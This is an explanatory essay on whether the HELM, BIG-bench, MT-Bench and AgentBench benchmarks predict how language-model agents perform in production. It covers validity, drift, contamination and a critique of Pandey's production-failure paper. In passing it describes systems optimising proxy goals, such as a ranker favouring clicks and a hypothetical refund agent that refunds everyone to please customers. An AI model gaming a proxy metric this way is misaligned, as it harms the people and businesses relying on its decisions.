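# Do HELM, MT-Bench, AgentBench and BIG-bench predict how language-model agents perform in production?

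## The four benchmarks and what it would mean for them to predict production

HELM, BIG-bench, MT-Bench and AgentBench are benchmarks for language models from 2022 and 2023. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can test a new model and compare its score with those of older models. HELM and BIG-bench consist mostly of questions with short answers. MT-Bench consists of short conversations, and AgentBench of small jobs that a model carries out on a computer, on a web page or in a game. A company choosing a model for real work often has little besides scores like these to go on. Researchers have reported the scores far more often than they have tested whether the scores predict how a model will do at that work.

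Agents do most of the work in question. An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools or acting on an environment. Suppose a shop uses one to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the refund policy, asks for a photograph, decides whether the case qualifies, sends the money through the payment system and writes back to the customer. A language model alone can't do this job, because it only takes in and produces text. It also needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop of steps. The refund agent's scaffold holds the policy text, the connection to the order database, a record of the conversation so far, and perhaps a rule that any refund above 200 dollars goes to a human. If the shop changes that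 rule, it has a different agent, even though the model is the same.

*Production* is the use of an agent on real tasks for real users. A mistake by the refund agent in production loses the shop money or leaves a customer with a cracked kettle, whereas a mistake in a test is only recorded as a failure. The shop might measure the agent's performance by counting the conversations it finishes without human help or the refunds an auditor later approves, or by asking customers for a rating. These measures can disagree. An agent that refunds everybody will please customers and finish most conversations alone, but the auditor will reject many of its refunds. So anyone who says that a benchmark predicts production performance has to say which measure they mean.

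### Questions with fixed answers: HELM and BIG-bench

HELM and BIG-bench are *static* benchmarks, in which the model answers a question in one or two turns and has no environment to act on.

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University created HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) reports results for 30 models on 42 scenarios. Each scenario represents a use case as a list of inputs with reference answers. Sixteen core scenarios cover tasks users might want done, such as answering questions, summarising news or detecting toxic comments. The other 26 isolate particular skills and risks, including reasoning, copying copyrighted books and writing disinformation.

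One HELM question, from a collection of exam questions, asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and offers anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The prompt puts up to five solved questions before the new one, the model picks an option, and a program checks the answer to measure accuracy. HELM has six other kinds of metric. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is accuracy after the testers add typos and similar noise, and fairness is accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect. Bias and toxicity concern the text that the model writes, and efficiency concerns the time and computing resources it uses. These extra metrics could matter a good deal. On questions about stories, one large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA fell from 72.6% accuracy to 38.9% when the inputs contained noise. The layout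 of the prompt could also change a score. Meta's model OPT got 79.1% on one set of multiple-choice questions when each option had its own prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the options appeared together after five solved examples.

HELM's results form a grid of scenarios by metrics, and Liang and colleagues filled 98 of the 112 cells for the core scenarios. They chose not to reduce the grid to one number. For nearly any two models, each does better than the other in some cells, so calling one better overall requires deciding which cells matter.

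BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is a larger and looser collection of tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), teams from OpenAI and Google built it with the wider AI and software communities, and human experts worked through the tasks to check them and set a human baseline. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) counts over 200 tasks, ranging from recommending a film to tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. In one of the simplest, the model has to give the truth value of an expression such as "(not True) or False", which is False, and a program compares its reply with the stored answer.

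Most later work uses a subset called BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH. It keeps 23 tasks, leaving out those with too few examples, no human baseline or complicated scoring, and those on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these 23 tasks are easier than the name suggests. Eight have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50% on them. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, a model can answer "triangle" whenever the input has three line commands, without working out the shape. The questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters.

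### Conversations with a model as judge: MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a test made up of questions such as "write me a travel blog post", which a program can't grade by comparing the response with a stored answer. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Each question has two turns. In one question, the user first asks for an engaging post about a trip to Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The second turn tests whether the model can follow a new instruction while keeping track of its earlier answer.

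A language model, called an *LLM judge*, grades the answers. For the usual score, OpenAI's GPT-4 marks each answer out of ten, and the final score is the average over 160 turns. In 2023, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a Meta model not trained as an assistant, scored 2.61.

MT-Bench depends on its LLM judge, so Zheng and colleagues checked the judge against people. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers from six models. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of the votes where neither side declared a tie, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random votes. This is a good result for the judge, though less impressive than the headline figure of "over 80%".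 The figures are averages, and LLM judges have systematic faults, such as a bias toward whichever answer comes first.

### Acting over many steps: AgentBench

AgentBench is the only one of the four whose tasks resemble the refund job in form. It is an *agentic* benchmark, a fixed set of tasks in which the model acts over several steps in a test environment. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents eight environments. Three involve code (an operating system, a database and a large store of linked facts), three are games (a card battle, riddles that the model solves by asking yes-or-no questions, and household chores in a text world) and two are on the web (shopping and browsing). Several are adapted from older datasets. The typical length of a task ranges from about five turns in the database to about 35 in the household.

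In one operating-system task, the model must "recursively set all directory files to read-only, excluding mine". It works in a real Ubuntu command line inside a sealed container. At each turn, the model writes a short thought and a command, and the test software runs the command and returns the terminal output. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or runs out of turns. The environment's score is the share of tasks completed successfully. Other environments use other measures, such as the reward in the card game or the portion of a riddle's plot that the model has uncovered.

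Because its eight environments differ so much in difficulty, AgentBench divides each model's score in an environment by the average score of all 27 models there, then averages the results. GPT-4 succeeded in 42.4% of the operating-system tasks, against an average of 10.8%, which gives it 3.9 for that environment. In shopping it scored 61.1 against an average of 30.7, which gives it 2.0. Its overall score of 4.01 means that it did about four times as well as the average model of mid-2023, but doesn't show how often it succeeded.

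Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the scaffold simple. It had no repeated attempts, search or reflection on earlier mistakes, and the software cut older turns when the history grew too long. They argued that prompting a model to think step by step and then act was the cheapest and most common way to deploy agents. That was reasonable in 2023, but the score still measures a model only in one rather bare scaffold.

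### What the authors said the scores show

None of the four groups set out to forecast how agents would do in production, though some came closer to it than others.

Liang and colleagues were the most careful. Their stated aim was transparency about what models can do, and their section on "relevance for practical use" mostly warns against overreading the results. They pointed out that in practice people adapt a model to their own field, often with far more than five examples, and that a model that does poorly on HELM may still suit them because it is small and easy to retrain. They advised practitioners to pick out the scenarios and metrics that match their own use before looking at the scores. The refund shop cannot follow this advice, because customer service is among the fields they said HELM did not cover at all. They also listed planning as a missing skill. HELM excludes the scaffold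 by design, because they chose to test the language model and not a system built for one scenario.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* describes BIG-bench's purpose as evaluating the capabilities and limitations of language models. That purpose concerns models in general rather than any particular deployment. Kazemi and colleagues called the benchmark's Hard subset a good proxy for general reasoning, but noted in the same passage that real-world reasoning problems usually involve much more text and more steps than the subset does.

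Zheng and colleagues argued that static benchmarks, including HELM, could not distinguish models that people like from models that they don't, and they called human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation. If that is right, an MT-Bench score gives some indication of how useful people will find a chatbot. They also had evidence from outside the test set. They ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and GPT-4's verdicts matched the visitors' votes about as well as they matched the graduate students'. But this agreement shows only that GPT-4 prefers the answers that people prefer. People may also prefer an answer that fails at the task. For example, a customer will probably prefer an answer that wrongly grants them a refund.

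The AgentBench paper makes the boldest statements. Liu and colleagues wrote that even GPT-4 was not yet a practically usable agent, but later took its 78% success rate on household tasks as a sign of "practical usability in this scenario". Both statements treat a benchmark score as evidence about use, and neither comes with a threshold or a comparison to any deployed agent. Whether a 78% success rate is usable depends on the consequences of the other 22%. Failed chores in a text world have no consequences, whereas a shop would switch off an agent that botched 22 of every hundred refunds.

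### Where the four stand in late 2026

HELM went through several successors and has now stopped. In December 2023 the Stanford group cut it down to a lighter version, which *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) presented as a test of capabilities only. They dropped the noisy inputs because robustness and fairness had tracked accuracy closely, and dropped calibration because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities. They added medical and legal questions and some translation. They also accepted a single summary number, ranking models by mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-4 came first. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, did worse because it often failed to give its answers in the required format. The group defended this penalty with agents in mind, since a program that has to parse the reply can't ignore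 a chatty preamble the way a human reader can. They still told readers not to overinterpret the rankings, "or the rankings of any benchmark".

HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard for general ability, followed, and then a series of specialised leaderboards. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) released one of these, *HELM Arabic*, as late as December 2025. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers maintain the software and anyone may still use it, but CRFM no longer adds new evaluations to the leaderboards. Models released since that date have no official HELM score, so whether HELM predicts production is now partly a historical question for a company choosing among the models of late 2026.

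BIG-bench no longer separates the strongest models. By early 2025 they scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), its subset of 23 difficult tasks, and Kazemi and colleagues observed that developers had stopped including BBH in their reports on new models. Their replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, swaps each of the 23 tasks for a harder one that tests a similar skill. For the task on true-or-false expressions, the team first tried longer expressions, but the model they were testing against still got them right by writing each one as a line of Python and evaluating it. The team then replaced "True" and "False" with statements in words that the model first had to judge.

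The score for Extra Hard is a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down much more than they do an ordinary average. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%. On that scale, the best general-purpose model of early 2025 got 9.8% and the best model with special training in reasoning got 44.8%. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) reports results on it and calls the scores of the strongest reasoning models modest. The older BBH now supplies questions for other research. For example, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses all 6,511 of its questions to study how well confidence estimates identify models' wrong answers.

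Researchers also still use MT-Bench and AgentBench. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of ten on MT-Bench in 2023, which left later models about one point of room to improve, and by 2024 researchers had a harder test of the same kind. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes this test, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena with baseline answers. MT-Bench remains a standard reference in work on LLM judges, such as *FairJudge* (2026). *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses AgentBench's household, operating-system, database and web-browsing tasks to study what models learn when they train on records of other agents' work. These research uses are different from a developer citing a benchmark score to sell a model.

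### Predictive validity

A shop would want any of these scores to have *predictive validity*, which is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. Psychologists and educators assess the predictive validity of entrance exams by comparing applicants' marks with their later university grades. In the HELM paper, Liang and colleagues discuss a different sort of validity, which is whether a test reflects the ability it is meant to measure. A test might reflect skill at legal summarisation perfectly and still not help the shop predict how well an agent will handle refunds.

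To measure predictive validity for refund agents, somebody would have to record the benchmark scores of several agents, put them all to work on comparable customers, and compare the scores with the outcome that matters. However, HELM, BIG-bench and MT-Bench score models, and AgentBench scores models in its own thin scaffold, while a shop's agent is a model running in the shop's scaffold. Two shops that use the same model therefore have the same benchmark scores. If one has good tools and a sensible rule about large refunds and the other has neither, their results will differ, and no benchmark score for the model can explain the difference.

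One kind of forecast, *level prediction*, estimates the success rate itself, for instance that the agent will settle 85% of refund requests correctly. The shop needs this to decide whether to deploy an agent, but the headline scores are badly suited to it. MT-Bench gives marks out of ten, and AgentBench's overall score is a multiple of the average model's performance in 2023. HELM Lite's mean win rate changes whenever someone adds a model to the list, even if the model being scored hasn't changed. BBH gives a percentage, but of puzzles solved rather than refund requests settled. Converting any of these scores to a refund success rate would first require production results from a fair number of agents.

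*Rank prediction* is forecasting which agent will do best, second best and so on. It is a weaker requirement for a benchmark to meet, and it is enough for a company that has already decided to deploy an agent and only has to choose one. But benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Zheng and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B scored higher than the smaller Vicuna-7B on exam questions (47.0 to 37.3) but lower on MT-Bench (2.61 to 5.95). At most one of these rankings can be correct for a given job.

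The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the *Spearman correlation*. It ranges from -1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical, and is 0 when they are unrelated. The invented numbers below show the benchmark scores of five refund agents and the share of requests each agent settled correctly some months later.

| Agent | Benchmark score | Success in production | Benchmark rank | Production rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
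|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 61% | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 76% | 66% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 71% | 52% | 3 | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| D | 64% | 55% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 58% | 40% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where S is that sum and n is the number of agents. With 5 agents, the correlation is 1 - (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8.

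The table shows that a benchmark can mislead even when its correlation with production is 0.8, which most people would call strong. It overstates success for every agent, by 15 points on average, so it fails at level prediction. A company that buys the top scorer gets agent A, although agent B is better. The sample is also very small. Five agents can finish in 120 different orders, eight of which give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a benchmark with no connection to refunds would reach that level about one time in fifteen.

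It also matters what the two rankings measure. In September 2025 Stanford CRFM compared its HELM Capabilities leaderboard with a new HELM leaderboard for very long inputs and found a Spearman correlation of 0.90. With eleven models, a correlation that high is unlikely to arise by chance. But it is a correlation between two tests from the same group, and CRFM notes in its announcement that the long-input leaderboard doesn't include realistic conversations with users or tool use, which make up most of a refund agent's work.

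*Failure prediction* is forecasting the kinds of error that will occur. A shop may care about this more than about the success rate, because some errors do much more harm than others. If an agent gets stuck and passes the customer to a human, an employee loses a few minutes, but if it pays out on a false claim, the shop loses the refund. AgentBench has the most relevant data of the four benchmarks, since Liu and colleagues sorted every run by how it ended. In the riddle tasks, 82.5% of runs ran out of turns. In the database tasks, 53.3% broke the required format, and in the household tasks, 64.1% ended with an action that the environment did not allow. A modern scaffold can catch many format errors before they do harm. The operating-system tasks are more worrying, because 75% of runs ended normally, with the model indicating that it had finished, while the average success rate was 10.8%.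 Most of those runs therefore ended with a wrong result, and the classification doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made.

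## What the designs leave out: single sessions, controlled inputs and fixed tasks

HELM, BIG-bench, MT-Bench and AgentBench test a model in single sessions, on controlled inputs and with fixed tasks. The refund agent has to handle a customer who returns the next day with a new complaint, an order database that stops responding, and a returns policy that the shop rewrites before Christmas. Objections to using benchmark scores as a forecast usually begin with these differences. But the four benchmarks vary in how much they simplify, and scores on a simplified test may still predict production performance well.

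### Single sessions

The objection fits HELM and BIG-bench best. Both give the model each question in a fresh prompt, so misreading one question loses one mark and doesn't affect later answers. If the refund agent misreads an order number, however, every later step concerns the wrong order.

MT-Bench has a second turn. Zheng and colleagues found that human judges favoured GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude more strongly on that turn than on the first, so a follow-up seems to reveal differences that a single question hides. But they wrote every follow-up in advance. One maths question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ - 9x - 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The second turn asks for an x that makes f(x) equal 0, so a model that got the first part right already has an answer to the second. A model that got it wrong receives the same follow-up, with no indication of its mistake. In production, a customer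 who gets a wrong answer about a refund will object, and the agent has to deal with the objection.

AgentBench goes much further, with tasks that run over many turns and mistakes that carry over within a task. An agent that deletes the wrong file on its second turn doesn't have the file on its third. In two of the games, another party responds to the model. Liu and colleagues wrote a simple opponent for the card battle and used GPT-3.5 as the host who answers questions about the riddles. But nothing carries over between tasks. Every operating-system task starts in a new container, and every database task starts with a newly built database. The refund agent works with records that aren't reset, so if it adds a wrong note to a customer's record on Monday, the note is still there on Friday, when the agent or a human colleague may rely on it.

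Most refund conversations end within one session, so a single-session test is fairly realistic for an agent that mainly reads records. It leaves out far more of the work of an agent that maintains the same software or calendar for months.

### Controlled inputs

HELM is the exception here because it includes deliberately corrupted inputs. Liang and colleagues changed capital letters and added common misspellings, then scored each model on its worst result across the versions of a question. For two scenarios, they also made small edits that change the correct answer, to check whether the model notices them.

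The worst-case rule makes the results hard to use as a forecast. If a model answers three versions of a question correctly and fails on the fourth, it gets no credit for that question. Customers don't choose the typos that will confuse the agent most, so HELM's finding that noise nearly halved one model's accuracy doesn't mean that ordinary typos would do the same in use. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good way to estimate when such noise should appear. They also left out two larger kinds of change, which are shifts in who is asking and what they ask about, and inputs designed to defeat the model. Finding such inputs takes many attempts against each model, but a shop that pays refunds will attract people willing to try.

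HELM's efficiency metric leaves out the time requests spend queueing when the provider's machines are busy. Liang and colleagues recognised that this time is part of the delay users experience, but they removed it because it depends on the provider's hardware and load, and they wanted to compare models. That was right for their purpose, but users of a deployed agent still have to wait in the queue. The choice also follows their general rule of using metrics that needed "no assumptions on the broader system/context". That context includes the scaffold, the tools and the load on the servers.

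The usual scores for BIG-bench and MT-Bench include no comparable tests with noisy inputs. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, BIG-Bench Hard keeps only tasks with multiple-choice answers or answers that a program can match exactly, so every question has a known correct answer. A refund request may not have a known correct answer until somebody asks for more information. Zheng and colleagues wrote all 80 MT-Bench questions themselves, and the ones they print are clear and complete.

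In AgentBench, the command line, the database and the web shop always respond, so a model gets an error message only when its own command was wrong. Liu and colleagues set each model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next piece of text every time. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but the score can't show how much an agent's results would vary between runs under the settings a company might use.

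Controlled conditions can also understate how well a model would perform in production. AgentBench's database tasks don't let a model retry after a badly formatted reply, so a model that often makes this mistake might do better in a scaffold that asks it to try again.

### Fixed tasks and drift

A fixed set of tasks lets researchers compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, but it leaves out *drift*, which is change over time in a deployed system's inputs, tools or outputs. The refund agent's inputs drift when the shop starts selling a new kind of product, and its tools drift when the delivery company changes the format of its tracking data.

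AgentBench's web tasks give some idea of how quickly fixed tasks go out of date. Liu and colleagues took the shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated store with about a million products copied from Amazon, and the browsing tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, stored as saved copies of the pages. About a year after Mind2Web's release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, tried 780 of its tasks on the live sites and found that 96 (12%) no longer applied. They had already left out tasks that mention particular dates, so the share for the whole collection was probably higher. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, later checked a random sample of 650 Mind2Web tasks and judged that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution.

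The 12% figure counts only tasks that had expired completely, while the 47% figure also includes tasks that a person could still complete by a new route, so the difference can't be read as a one-year rise. Within about two years, though, a good part of the collection had stopped matching the live web.

Xue and colleagues explain that saved pages are also incomplete copies, so an agent can't explore the site beyond the path that a human annotator recorded. AgentBench scores its browsing tasks by the share of the model's steps that match such a recording. A model that uses the search box where the annotator used a menu gets no credit for that step, even if the search box would have led to the same product. *WebRetriever* (2026) similarly criticizes tests on saved pages for struggling to capture exploration and robustness to changing sites. AgentBench's browsing environment is therefore closer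 to a static benchmark than the description "acting over several steps" suggests.

The obvious remedy is to test on live websites, but this makes results harder to compare than with fixed tasks. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and promised to replace tasks as they break. In early 2025 the best agent they tested, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks according to human graders. Later that year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported results for 22 other combinations of model and scaffold. The best, which used the newer model GPT-5, reached 42.3%. The agents differed and the websites may have changed in between, so we can't tell from these two scores how much of the gap is due to the agents.

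### Seven production failures

One recent paper turns these observations into a direct case against all four benchmarks. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, argues that HELM, BIG-bench, MT-Bench and AgentBench were designed to measure what a model can do in a controlled test and so miss the ways in which systems fail during continuous operation. Pandey, an independent researcher, describes seven such failures and gives an example of each from large production systems:

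- **Cascading error.** A system for matching client records picked the wrong one of two near-identical clients. The next steps fetched that client's profile and applied risk rules to it. Every step passed its own checks, and the mistake took several days to come to light.
- **Silent tool degradation.** A profile service began to time out, and the system filled the gaps with old or default values. It wrongly approved some requests while its logs showed no failures.
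- **Narrowing outputs.** A recommender learned a pattern that reliably attracted engagement and began showing people repetitive content. Its accuracy metrics stayed healthy, and the team took one to two weeks to detect the problem.
- **Inconsistency across entry points.** An access-control service received the same question, whether a user may open a resource, in plain language from one interface and as structured data from another. It gave different answers.
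- **Wrong explanations.** A risk scorer flagged the right cases, but the software that explained its decisions blamed geography and not the behaviour that had actually raised the score. Engineers then debugged the wrong part of the system.
- **Errors under time pressure.** A system with 100 to 150 milliseconds for each decision skipped some of its data look-ups when traffic was heavy. It still answered on time, but its answers got worse.
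- **Proxy goals.** A ranking system that was supposed to promote useful content came to favour whatever people clicked on. Clicks rose while retention and trust drifted down over several weeks.

Several of these systems (a recommender, a content ranker and a risk scorer) were older kinds of machine learning, not language-model agents, and 150 milliseconds leaves a language model little time to work through several steps. Agents could still fail in the same ways. The refund agent might confuse two kettle orders and apply the refund policy correctly to the wrong one, or read an old delivery date from a cache and refuse a valid claim.

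Pandey goes too far in calling all seven failures unique to production. A tester could feed an agent stale data or send it the same request in two formats before release, and researchers have measured the effects of tool faults and rephrased requests this way. Narrowing outputs and proxy goals are harder to reproduce in a test because they develop through weeks of feedback from real users.

Pandey then rates how well different evaluation methods would detect each failure. In the table below, "yes" means the method would reliably reveal the failure within one round of evaluation, and "partial" means it might do so late or only under certain conditions. PAEF, the Production Agentic Evaluation Framework, is Pandey's own proposed set of monitors that run continuously on live traffic.

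| Failure | Accuracy metrics | AgentBench | MT-Bench | PAEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | partial | partial | no | yes |
| Silent tool degradation | no | no | no | yes |
| Narrowing outputs | no | no | no | yes |
| Inconsistency across entry points | no | no | partial | yes |
| Wrong explanations | no | no | no | yes |
| Errors under time pressure | partial | no | no | yes |
| Proxy goals | no | no | no | yes |

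Pandey did not run any of the four benchmarks, and these ratings are not based on measurements. The table has no column for HELM or BIG-bench, although the paper's argument covers both. Leaving out HELM matters most for inconsistency across entry points, because Pandey writes that benchmarks test each input once and in one form, but HELM's noise tests ask the same question in several forms. MT-Bench asks each question in only one form, yet the table rates it "partial" in that row, and the paper doesn't explain the rating.

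Even if every rating were correct, the table would have a more basic limitation. It rates whether a method can *detect* a failure in a running system, while a company choosing a model wants to know whether a score can *predict* which agent will fail less often. A driving test can't detect a crash that happens a year later, but drivers who pass it easily might still have fewer crashes. Similarly, AgentBench can't detect the shop's stale delivery data, but the models that do well on it might also be the ones that flag a delivery date that makes no sense. Whether they are is an empirical question that Pandey's ratings don't address.

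### Pandey's four experiments

The paper also reports four experiments, on narrowing outputs, silent tool degradation, cascading error and wrong explanations. Pandey generated synthetic sequences of numbers that imitate patterns seen in production and applied the PAEF metrics to them, without running any language model. The paper's limitations section calls the data "public benchmark datasets", which contradicts its account of the method.

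To model narrowing outputs, Pandey simulated five weeks with 100 outputs each. The outputs fell into 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. PAEF's diversity score is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so it necessarily fell from 0.200 to 0.030. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 because Pandey had set it to be flat, though the paper presents this as the key result. The simulation shows how each metric would change if diversity collapsed while accuracy held steady, but not how often that happens.

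Pandey's reported numbers don't support the further claim that entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories, gave an earlier warning than diversity. Entropy was 0.965, 0.979, 0.900, 0.973 and 0.867 over the five weeks, so it first fell in the third week, when diversity fell too. Accuracy never fell by more than a point or two, so the simulation also can't show that diversity gives two weeks' warning of a fall in accuracy.

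The experiment on tool degradation simulated 200 tool calls in four stages. The share of incomplete responses rose from 4% to 22%, 40% and 58%, while the accuracy of the resulting decisions fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. PAEF flagged the problem at the second stage, because the share of incomplete responses had passed 20%. A team watching only accuracy would probably have missed it, which is a reasonable argument for monitoring tools directly. It would be most useful for the shop to know how much accuracy an agent really loses when over half of its tool responses are incomplete, but the experiment did not measure this, because the three-point loss was part of the simulation's design.

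The cascading-error experiment contains an arithmetic mistake, so the scores reported for its failure cases are not values of the metric the paper defines. Pandey gave each step of a five-step process a confidence between 0 and 1. In the failure cases, one or two steps had low confidence and the later steps continued as normal. The formula takes the average confidence of all five steps and subtracts half the average confidence of the steps after the first low-confidence one. When the first step has low confidence, the two averages are 0.762 and 0.875, so the score should be 0.762 - 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.32, but the paper reports 0.462. The other two failure cases should score about 0.32 and 0.28, but the paper reports 0.464 and 0.350. All three reported scores are exactly 0.30 below the average confidence, so Pandey seems to have applied a flat penalty instead of the formula. The healthy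 process scores 0.906 under either rule, so the error doesn't change which cases look bad.

A larger problem is that the metric would miss the failure that inspired it. It flags a problem only when a step reports low confidence, but in Pandey's production example, the system picked the wrong client *with high confidence*. Catching such a case requires knowing whether the system's confidence can be trusted, which HELM's calibration metric measures, at least for single questions.

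The last experiment used a risk-scoring formula that gave most weight to how quickly a customer was making transactions and very little to geography. When the explanation wrongly ranked geography first, PAEF's consistency score fell from 0.907 to 0.357, and setting the geography value to zero hardly changed the prediction. Accuracy stayed the same because the explanation doesn't affect the decision. The check worked in this example, but it needs access to the inputs and to a numerical ranking of their importance. An agent that explains a refund decision in ordinary sentences doesn't provide such a ranking.

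The paper's most valuable observation is that in six of the seven failures, a metric the team was monitoring still looked good while the quality of the decisions fell. A shop that measures its refund agent by the number of conversations it finishes without human help should take this seriously. But the experiments test PAEF on patterns built to trigger it and provide no evidence about how well any of the four benchmarks predicts performance in production.

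### When a missing condition spoils a forecast

The general argument predates Pandey. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, wrote that even the latest benchmarks could not predict real-world performance. Their main example was a chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian court held the airline to the promise. Saxon and colleagues presumed that the chatbot ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which had excellent scores on general benchmarks, and doubted that such scores could have predicted this mistake. They were probably right, but a single incident can't show whether models with higher scores make fewer such mistakes, and they didn't compare scores with outcomes across several systems.

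As a remedy, Saxon and colleagues proposed a new profession of "model metrology", named after the science of measurement, to help companies build tests for their own uses. A good test would be constrained by rules that experts in the job write down and the system must obey. It would be dynamic, with new cases each time so that models can't memorise the answers. And it would be easy for a company to run on its own model with its own rules. For a customer-service agent, a second language model could play a panicked traveller, a child pranking the system or somebody fishing for a big discount, and a program could check the agent's replies against the policy. The refund shop could do this today with its actual scaffold, and it would learn more about its own agent than it does from an MT-Bench score. It would need to repeat the test as its policy and customers changed, and Saxon and colleagues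 accept that dynamic tests go stale too.

Both papers argue that because a benchmark lacks some condition of production, its scores can't predict production. Whether that follows depends on the kind of prediction. Suppose that agent A scores 90% on a benchmark and agent B scores 80%, and that production conditions cut every agent's success rate by 40%. Agent A would then succeed 54% of the time and agent B 48%. The benchmark scores would be far above both agents' production success rates but would still rank the agents correctly, so a company that only wants the better agent could rely on them. The company could also correct the predicted success rates by measuring the 40% loss for one agent and applying it to the others.

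Now suppose that agent A copes badly with tool faults and keeps only half of its benchmark score in production, while agent B keeps 70%. Agent A then succeeds 45% of the time and agent B 56%, so the order reverses. B overtakes A whenever it keeps more than 1.125 (90/80) times the share of its score that A keeps. If A keeps 60%, B has to keep more than 67.5%. If B had scored only 45% on the benchmark, it would have to keep more than twice the share that A keeps. Conditions that a benchmark leaves out therefore change the ranking only if agents differ enough in their sensitivity to them, and agents with similar scores are the most likely to change places.

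Benchmarks are less reliable for predicting failures than for ranking agents. A benchmark whose tools never break can't show how an agent behaves when they do, even if it ranks the agents correctly. The shop might buy the right agent and still not know that it invents a delivery date whenever the tracking service is down.

Pan and colleagues found a reversed order in a small test. They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MindAct on 40 Mind2Web tasks, using both the saved pages and the live websites. MindAct had been trained on Mind2Web's recorded tasks.

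| Model | Steps correct on saved pages | Milestones reached on live sites | Tasks done with at most one error, saved pages | Tasks done with at most one error, live sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

MindAct went from first place on saved pages to last on live sites. With only 40 tasks, the evidence is thin. MindAct completed three tasks on the live sites without any error, and the other two models completed four each. The scoring also differed, because a model had to match the recorded steps on saved pages but could take any route that passed certain milestones on live sites. This partly explains why the GPT models did better on live sites.

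GPT-4 stayed ahead of GPT-3.5 in every column of the table, so only the model trained on Mind2Web's own recordings changed places.

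## Audits of the scores: leaked answers, faulty grading and fragile rankings

MindAct did best on Mind2Web's saved pages after training on Mind2Web's own recordings, and anyone comparing it with GPT-4 could allow for that. Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's questions by accident, because people post the questions on the web, where developers collect training text. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, or somewhere the model can reach during the test. A contaminated score overstates how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind, and is an even weaker guide to how it would handle production work such as refunds. Wrong answer keys and unreliable judges also distort scores, and the way a leaderboard combines scores can decide which model comes first.

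### BIG-bench and its canary string

BIG-bench's creators tried to prevent contamination by putting a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in the benchmark's files. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) explains that developers can search their training data for the string and remove the documents that contain it, and that researchers can probe a finished model for signs that it has seen the string.

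The filter works only if developers apply it. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that portions of BIG-bench had inadvertently got into GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test in which GPT-4-base, the version without assistant training, exactly reproduced large portions of the code for four of the 19 tasks tested, including one on simple arithmetic.

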